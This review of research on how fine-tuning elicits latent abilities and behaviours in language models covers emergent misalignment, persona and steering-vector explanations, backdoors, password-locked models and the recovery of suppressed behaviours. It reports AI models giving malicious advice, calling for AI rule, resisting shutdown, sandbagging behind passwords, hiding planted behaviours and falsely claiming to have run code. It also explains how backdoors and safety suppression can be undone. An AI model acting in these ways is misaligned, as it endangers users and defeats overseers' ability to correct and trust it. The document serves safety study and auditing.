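They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. On Olmo3-7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than other methods, so its failure on reasoning doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a linear layer can read it out.

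The measure is seriously limited because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Every length in the study is therefore an upper bound, and some of the bounds are probably very loose. Before post-training, for example, SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, the size of a complete new set of weights. But the largest training set in the study is only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored those examples and repeated the training should reproduce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

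A short program can also teach a new ability instead of bringing out an existing one, because the definition counts bits and ignores computing time. A few kilobytes of code can hold the rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play. If this code ran for long enough on a randomly initialised network, it would produce a strong player, even though the network had no chess ability to elicit. The definition excludes such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the model. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this complexity, so deciding whether a particular task meets the requirement takes judgment.

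### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a particular training run absorbed, instead of looking for the shortest possible program. They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and an agreed training procedure. Alice has questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions.

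Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. After each answer, both train their copies of the model on it in the same way. At the end Bob has Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights.

Some of what Alice sent will help with new questions and some won't. The excess description length, or EDL, keeps only the useful part:

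EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits Alice needs to send answer i, n is the number of answers, and L is the average number of bits needed to send an answer to a new question using the final model. If the answers are random letters from a set of eight, each takes 3 bits to send, and a new one still takes 3 bits after training. The EDL is then zero, however well the model has memorised the training answers.

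The same eight letters can show how elicitation differs from teaching. Suppose a model starts by giving every letter a probability of one eighth.

In the elicitation case, the model can already apply eight complete rules for answering any question, and on each question the rules give eight different letters. It lacks only the information about which rule to use. The first answer takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so every later answer takes 0 bits.

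In the teaching case, the questions come at random from eight unrelated topics, each with its own correct letter. One example teaches the model the letter for that topic and nothing about the other seven. These are the average results, in bits:

| Examples | Elicitation, total EDL | Elicitation, EDL per example | Teaching, total EDL | Teaching, EDL per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
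| 4 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 22.3 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 24.0 | 0.37 |

With four examples in the teaching case, Alice sends 9.9 bits on average. The final model still lacks about 59% of the topics, so sending a new answer with it takes 1.76 bits, and sending four would take 7.0. The difference is 2.9 bits, almost the same as in the elicitation case, so a single measurement at this point would not distinguish the two cases.

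Elicitation and teaching produce different curves for EDL per example. In elicitation, the curve falls from the start. In teaching, it first rises, because the earliest examples cover too few topics to help much with new questions. It peaks at around 12 examples and then falls as topics repeat.

Real tasks are less clear-cut, partly because almost all of them also involve an answer format. A model learns the format quickly, so EDL per example falls early even when the underlying skill is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself.

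They report that experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and other models show the expected shapes. The most convincing test deliberately gave a model a related skill first, such as multiplication in ordinary symbols. A task that had previously looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and it took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* (2026) extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a comparable score. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to produce a large share of a model's best performance.

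EDL also gives a rough idea of when an adapter is too small. Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 absorbed bits per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 in teaching. A rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, so it would begin to fall behind at roughly 650 to 6,500 bits in elicitation and at more than 65,000 in teaching. They leave open why the limits differ.

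EDL depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can change it for the same model and data. The theory covers only supervised training. EDL also doesn't show how a model improved its predictions, so a shortcut that works on the test questions counts in full. A skill the model only partly has will presumably produce a curve between the two shapes.

### From a hundred parameters to thirteen

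The number of trained parameters is a cruder measure, but it sets an upper limit on how much information training can store. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, so the last part of the improvement required by far the most parameters, a pattern also seen with program length. The relationship between parameters trained and gap recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve across several tasks and model families. Random selection doesn't always work. In Sehanobish and Lovering's reinforcement learning experiments, training 10,000 random adapter entries achieved almost nothing.

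Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower by building a special adapter. They first decomposed each weight matrix W into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly W connects them, and in the main experiments they kept only the top two pairs. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the decomposition of W, and each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model may have as few as one trained parameter.

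These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues think the reason is what a model has to absorb in each kind of training. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward of right or wrong, which carries at most 1 bit of information. They used 7,500 problems with four attempts each, for three passes, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. Supervised training rewards the model for matching every word of a worked solution, including incidental phrasing, which leaves a tiny adapter little capacity for whatever makes answers correct. This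 is a hypothesis. It could also matter that reinforcement learning trains on text the model wrote itself, to which it already assigns high probability.

The rise from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much mathematical ability the training brought out. Under the test conditions that Morris and colleagues used for harder problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without the training, so a change of prompt or answer format may account for much of the 15-point gain. The results on harder problems are better evidence of improvement. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 parameters and to 53.2% after training 196, compared with 55.2% after full training.

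Training a few parameters can in principle produce a new ability from the fixed ones, but 208 bits leave very little room for that. They can select one of a family of slightly altered models, one of which was much better at mathematics. The ability was almost certainly in Qwen's weights already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mostly changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

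The same may not be true of other models or subjects. All the tasks were mathematical. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to perform equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included problems similar to those in the tests. Smaller models also needed more trained parameters than larger ones.

### From abilities to behaviours

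The contrast between elicitation and teaching can also apply to something a model is able to do but rarely does. Kane and colleagues call their method of looking for such hidden tendencies limited-parameter fine-tuning. As in their experiments with planted behaviours, they train only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters on blatant examples, typically for 100 steps. A second language model then scores the answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in any case, they divide by the score after training all the parameters:

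recovery = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all)

A high recovery means little without a comparison, because one model may learn everything faster than another, and one behaviour may be easier for every model to learn than another. Kane and colleagues therefore use two kinds of control. They use the same examples to train other models that are not known to have the behaviour, and they train the same model on examples of other behaviours.

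The researchers tested every combination of the five model organisms and their planted behaviours at 5% of the parameters. Four of the models recovered nearly all of their own planted behaviour, but not the behaviours planted in the others. The fifth had been trained to leave long lists unfinished, a behaviour that all five models learned poorly.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that were given planted behaviours and then trained not to admit to them. One had learned to express scepticism about AI legislation, and the researchers trained it on the related theme of dismissing internal safety checks and urging fast deployment. All seven models picked up their related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly with 10 to 20% of the adapter's parameters.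 The team chose these seven because their planted behaviours were clearly visible before any fine-tuning, so subtler ones might be harder to detect.

Other researchers had already searched automatically for prompts that trigger unexpected behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which provided an independent check. Kane and colleagues ran the model on their test prompts before fine-tuning, and it scored at most 1 out of 100 for each of the three behaviours in the table. They then trained it on 500 examples of each behaviour.

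| Behaviour | Result of the earlier search | Recovery at 5% of adapter parameters | First sign among the controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming to have run code | found | 0.64 | – |
| Lashing out in anger | not found in about 1,000,000 attempts | 0.00 | 0.24 at 10% |
| Recommending hard drugs | not found in about 920,000 attempts | 0.00 | 0.11 at 15% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 runs from 0.50 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The choice of controls is a more serious problem. Developers train models specifically not to abuse users or recommend dangerous drugs, so these two behaviours may have been harder to train into Qwen than false claims about code. Also, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the control examples while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code claims, and one model's writing may have been easier for Qwen to imitate.

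An experiment on Google's Gemma3-27b-it largely avoids the problem of resistance. Gemma sometimes expresses distress after several failed attempts at a puzzle. The controls were answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, and there is no reason to expect safety training to discourage either. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, recovery was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. Gemma's distress score was already 15 out of 100 before training, and it rose to 35 with 5% of the parameters and 39 with all of them. Counting only the increase, recovery is still 0.83.

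Gemma can write Greek when asked, so the zero for Greek means only that the model had no tendency to answer English questions in Greek. Limited-parameter fine-tuning detects how close a behaviour is to a model's defaults, not whether the model is capable of it.

### Why the fraction matters

Fine-tuning reveals the difference between a hidden behaviour and an absent one only when it can change an intermediate number of parameters. If it can change too few, the model's outputs hardly move and both behaviours score near zero. If it can change all of them, 100 steps on several hundred blatant examples are enough to establish either behaviour, so both score high. With an intermediate number, training can strengthen a tendency that the rest of the network already supports, but it can't yet build one without that support.

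Full training can distort the comparison in another way. Gemma's distress score peaked at 61 after 20 steps of full training and then fell to 39, below the scores of 42 to 51 it reached with 10 to 25% of the adapter's parameters. Its recovery at those fractions is therefore above 1, which reflects the weak result of full training more than the tendency itself.

Most of the planted behaviours stood out best at 3 to 10% of the parameters, but the unfinished lists needed 10 to 50%, so Kane and colleagues try a range of fractions and compare each result with the controls. Even 5% of an adapter in models of this size is likely to be hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, compared with the 13 that were enough for Qwen2.5's mathematics, so the absolute count means little outside a particular training set-up. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour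 or detects one that isn't there. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour to begin with, and a positive result doesn't show which prompts would trigger that behaviour in ordinary use.

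## Why a narrow training set changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that its training examples didn't cover. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers on many other subjects. Researchers explain it in two main ways. Training may affect almost everything the model writes by adding one vector to its activations, or it may select a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

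### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found the effect by accident. They were testing whether models can describe tendencies they picked up in fine-tuning, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They collected 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, and paired each with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then fine-tuned several models on this set, including GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT.

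The trained model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, an account of the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to code. When they asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should rule the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Misaligned answers, meaning malicious or dangerous ones like these, made up 20% of its responses to eight selected questions and about 6% of its responses to a broader set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

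The flawed code alone does not explain the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the most important control, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Training on that version largely avoided the broad misalignment. They also compared their insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. A general loss of safety training is therefore not enough to produce the effect either.

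*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice and instruction, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

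Small details of the data can still affect such results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined how quickly a few good examples could undo the misalignment, and attributed most of the apparent speed to a difference in the length of the training answers.

### One vector added everywhere

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that trained LoRA adapters often act as constant steering vectors. They studied tasks in which a fine-tuned model draws a conclusion that no single training example contains. In one, the model learns to pick the riskier of two options without seeing them labelled as risky, and is then tested on whether it describes itself as a risk-taker. In another, it learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and has to identify City 12345.

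One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a vector that pushes the model's activations towards a concept the base model already represents, such as risk. Training strengthens this vector because it lowers the error on every training example, and the adapter then adds it whatever the prompt is about. The model's later layers use the representation of risk for many purposes, including choosing between options and describing a person, so the vector would also change answers to unrelated questions.

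In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions, but it used practically one, even on the unrelated passage. This doesn't show that it added the same vector every time, because cosine similarity doesn't measure length and the researchers counted opposite directions as the same.

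Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector is a better test. When Wang, Engels and colleagues averaged the adapter's additions and used the result as a steering vector, the model still drew the right conclusions, though less reliably. Steering vectors they trained from scratch, without an adapter, did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. In the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the code name, so the addition was the same in every prompt but not at every token. Training with different random seeds gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so a concept evidently doesn't need one unique direction for a steering vector to work.

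A backdoor seems to need more than a constant vector, because the model has to take risks when a trigger appears in the prompt and play safe otherwise. Yet one trained vector, added at the last token of every prompt, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The likely reason is that attention makes the vector's effect depend on the prompt. Suppose an attention head at the last token divides its attention equally among ten earlier tokens. If the added vector raises the score of a trigger token by 5 and leaves the other scores alone, the trigger's share rises from 10% to

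e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 94%

The head then passes on mostly what the trigger token carries, which may push the answer towards risk. Without the trigger, all ten attention shares stay at 10%. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the base model's attention queries at the last token in every layer, which supports this explanation. But neither the vector nor an adapter let the model report that it had a backdoor, the ability this task was meant to test.

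None of these tasks is emergent misalignment, but the same account has since explained another odd effect, called subliminal learning. One copy of a model is instructed to love cats and writes sequences of numbers, and a second copy trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the training shifted the second copy's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the first's. Resetting the activations' component in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four animals, steering the original model with the corresponding vector had no effect, and training on the numbers didn't pass on the preference either.

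The preference transferred only with low-rank training, and full fine-tuning reproduced steering vectors less consistently. The constant-vector account may therefore partly reflect how adapters behave rather than how fine-tuning works in general.

### Traces on unrelated text

If narrow fine-tuning adds much the same vector everywhere, that vector should be visible on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it by running the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations h:

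δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

They then checked which words this vector made more likely, and steered the fine-tuned model with an amplified version of the vector. One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. When they steered it this way and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The method was tested on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word, and others had learned to give bad advice or to favor cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had learned, and a second model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

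| What the agent had | Broadly right (at least 2) | Detailed (at least 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The vector seems to be a form of overfitting. When Minder and colleagues reset the activations along it to their original values, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text. A narrow dataset contains no ordinary text, so training doesn't penalize a vector that makes such text harder to predict.

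Mixing ordinary text into the training data adds the pressure to keep unrelated answers unchanged that a narrow training set lacks. In one experiment, researchers added web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 texts considerably weakened the traces of fine-tuning, and with 40,000, an agent examining those traces no longer identified even the broad subject of the documents on average. The added texts also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

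These results suggest that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones. Somewhat broader training for a particular field left weaker traces than narrow training did, though they were still partly readable. Chat tuning, which covers many subjects and tasks, left little or no trace of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly fine-tuned models with base models, so that the difference also included all the chat training, the agent still did about as well as before. Narrowly trained models more realistically represent what happens when a customer fine-tunes a chat model on a few thousand documents about one subject.

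Finding little misalignment on general tests doesn't show that a model is safe. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that diluting bad data can hide misalignment from these tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data.

### A character learned in pretraining

The constant-vector account explains how a concept spreads, but not why training on insecure code brings out malice rather than, say, sloppiness. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it or appear in it. In their view, later training refines one character, the assistant, and each new example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

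In terms of odds, an answer y to a request x changes the balance between a malicious and a helpful character like this:

new odds = old odds × P(y given x, malicious) / P(y given x, helpful)

If a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to slip a flaw into the code, one example raises the odds that the programmer is malicious tenfold. The odds hardly change if the user asked for flawed code for a security course, because both characters would supply it. This accounts for the result of the security-course control. Taken literally, though, the formula would make the model certain that the programmer is malicious after a few dozen examples, whereas the actual model still gave mostly normal answers after 6,000. The examples also fit other characters, such as a sarcastic or incompetent one, and gradient training doesn't have to follow the rules of probability.

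Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found activations that fit this explanation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active its 2.1 million directions were before and after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. They steered the model with the 1,000 most promising directions and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed it. They selected the ten for having such effects, so the stronger evidence is that the toxic persona was active in every misaligned model they examined.

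After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. The rewards were only scores, with no malicious text to copy, so most of the persona's traits must have come from the model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar shifts in other models. Directions associated with sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those associated with refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

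Nadaf looked for the character before any misalignment training had taken place. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with and without these directions:

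| | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The model trained without these directions showed no misalignment, but it didn't learn to give the bad advice either. That makes the result less impressive, because removing the directions may have prevented the model from imitating a bad adviser at all. Removing them after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that already had chat training, so they may not come from pretraining.

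He also failed to reproduce the result of the security-course control in the model's free answers. Training on plain insecure code made 1.8 to 5.2% of them misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the version presented as course material. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more for the plain version. The control that best supports the persona explanation may therefore give different results in different models.

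### Linking two behaviours on purpose

If fine-tuning selects characters, it should be possible to invent a character, describe it to a model, and bring out all its traits by training the model on only one. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* with three invented characters. One explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Another was an alien who studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and the third loved owls and acacia trees.

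In one experiment, researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia entries and extracts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. After this stage, the rate of unwanted behaviours was still 0%. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers showing one of the character's traits, such as the rubber-duck style. The character's other trait then appeared in 23 to 93% of answers to questions about that trait. When the models were trained on the questions and answers without the documents, they showed only the trait in those answers.

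The effect was fairly specific. Qwen3.5-9B showed the linked behaviour in 49 to 93% of answers after training on the right trait, but in at most 10% after training on a similar one, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. The owl-lover documents partly taught this specificity, because they were written to convey that anyone who preferred another animal would also prefer another tree. The alien's description contained no such rule, yet the results were similar.

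Links could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

In the simplest version of the shared-direction account, the documents made the two traits' directions overlap. Hahm and colleagues tested this by taking the vector for one trait, subtracting the part that pointed towards the other trait, and steering the model with the rest. The second trait still appeared in up to 60 to 80% of answers. Those are the highest rates from many layers and steering strengths, with only ten questions each. Still, some of the link must come from how later layers respond to the vector, so measuring the angle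 between the two directions can miss it.

### Side effects of ordinary-looking data

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets that look harmless, unlike insecure code or bad medical advice, but still cause a chosen behaviour, such as acting distressed, resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the 19th century. One of their methods imitates evolution. A language model writes a short description of a dataset and then about 150 examples to match. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and score the result. They keep the best descriptions, alter them slightly and repeat. They also ran three other search methods, and used stronger models that had played no part in the search to check the results.

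This produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed the side effect from a list of eight, they were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, was right 86% of the time.

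The side effects mostly carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues trained five more models on each dataset, and 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effect no AI judge had guessed, 53% did. Most of these effects must therefore come from something in the data that different models learn, unlike the effects of number sequences in subliminal learning, which rarely carry over between models.

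The 6,575 datasets are weak evidence of how often ordinary data has side effects, since the researchers searched for data that had them. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. Two thirds of the datasets shown to the researchers made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that almost any fine-tuning on their data made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with stock disclaimers. If so, fine-tuning changed how the model answers by default without giving it a new character.

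### Where the explanations agree and differ

A character can correspond to a direction in a model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a network that control character traits, and the "toxic persona" is one such direction in GPT-4o. The two explanations therefore share several predictions. A few examples should be enough to change the model's behaviour, because the model already represents what they have in common. Adding the right vector to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should produce the behaviour, and removing the vector from a fine-tuned model should weaken the behaviour. Success in such experiments doesn't favour either explanation.

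If all bad data pushed a model in one general direction of misalignment, models trained on different datasets should shift in similar ways. Earlier work had found this for bad medical, financial and sports advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and included insecure code. The average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a single direction for all misalignment, though each dataset could still have its own direction.

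Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. In a second set of tests, they instructed the original models to act evil, and the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character.

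The models in that average differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 with either method, while for Gemma the instruction produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction. The persona explanation doesn't require the new character to appear equally in every context. A model may well shift its idea of the assistant most on prompts that resemble the ones where it saw the assistant behave badly. But the explanation would need to include that rule to predict these results.

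*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. A set of several traits, which different data strengthens to different degrees, explains this better than one general direction or one stock villain character does.

On this view, fine-tuning mostly changes how active a model's existing traits are, so the original traits should remain usable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this directly. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model, which lowered the rate of misaligned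 answers and raised the honesty score above its original level.

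## Suppressed behaviour that returns after further training

Customers often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, and this may bring back a behaviour its developer had suppressed. The return alone is weak evidence that the behaviour was there all along, because fine-tuning can also produce behaviours a model never had. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare the return with how a model learns the same behaviour from scratch.

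### The relearning argument

Suppose a model needs n₁ examples to regain a suppressed behaviour, and a comparable model that never had the behaviour needs n₂ examples to learn it. The first model's head start is

1 − n₁/n₂

If 200 examples restore the behaviour and a control model that never had it needs 2,000 to learn it, the suppressed model needed 90% fewer examples and must have kept something that made the behaviour easier to learn. If the control also needs only 200, the quick return is no evidence that anything survived. The suppressed model's result is the same in both cases, so only the comparison with the control can distinguish them.

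A fair control should show the behaviour as rarely as the suppressed model does. In the simple two-answer model described earlier, raising the behaviour's rate to 50% takes almost four times as much training from one in a million as from 5%. A suppressed model that still misbehaves occasionally will therefore relearn the behaviour sooner than a control that almost never does, but that difference was already visible in their outputs before the further training.

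The control should also go through the suppression training, because that training may have taught the suppressed model a format that helps it learn the new examples, or a contrary habit that makes them harder to learn. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the old behaviour is gone, since a contrary habit could also cause it.

The size of a head start is also a poor measure of how much of a skill survived. In Jain and colleagues' toy models, one skill came back when researchers removed a few neurons, yet its head start in reverse fine-tuning was only about a third.

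For a large model, a proper control may require a second round of pretraining without the behaviour, which hardly anyone can afford. Researchers can avoid this by suppressing an ability they know the model has, or by studying a behaviour so specific that the further training examples couldn't teach it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model such as Pythia-1B. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Anyone with the password could confirm that the ability was still there and measure it. The question was whether fine-tuning could bring it out without the password.

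On tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries at most 2 bits, whereas a complete program shows in detail what sort of answer the trainer wants. The models never quite recovered their hidden performance at explaining errors, probably because they couldn't imitate those demonstrations well.

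Training on one locked skill also unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and when both programming and mathematics were locked, training on one restored the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although the locks were then weaker. Demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked were not very effective. The models had apparently learned something close to a single switch between good and bad answers, and training on good answers in any locked subject could flip it.

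Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked models imitated Pythia-1B so closely that they produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

When the researchers trained the locked models on more of the weak model's bad answers, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the unlocking may therefore come from further training disrupting the lock, whatever the examples contain.

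These locks were probably easier to undo than a natural one would be, because the locking data included good answers and so had just trained the models in the skill being suppressed. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those given the lock in later fine-tuning, but the number was still fairly small.

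### Memorised books

The exact wording of a novel is specific enough for the second route, because a model can't learn it from a training set that doesn't contain it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing task based on one author's books. They compared the models' writing with 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Each test prompt described the content of a passage, and the researchers discounted any wording that the prompt had supplied.

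Before fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced long passages by unrelated authors, some of more than 460 words. Even a writer who guessed each next word correctly half the time would get 460 in a row only about once in 10¹³⁸ attempts. Neither chance nor the fine-tuning data could have produced these passages, so no control model is needed.

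Liu and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five words. Coverage averaged 7.4% for the original GPT-4o, and 48.5% for the three Murakami-trained models on books by other authors. The 48.5% figure overstates how much continuous text the models produced, because about three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and the researchers pooled many attempts at each passage. Matches were longer for some books. For the Murakami-trained GPT-4o, matches of 50 words or more covered 69% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman.

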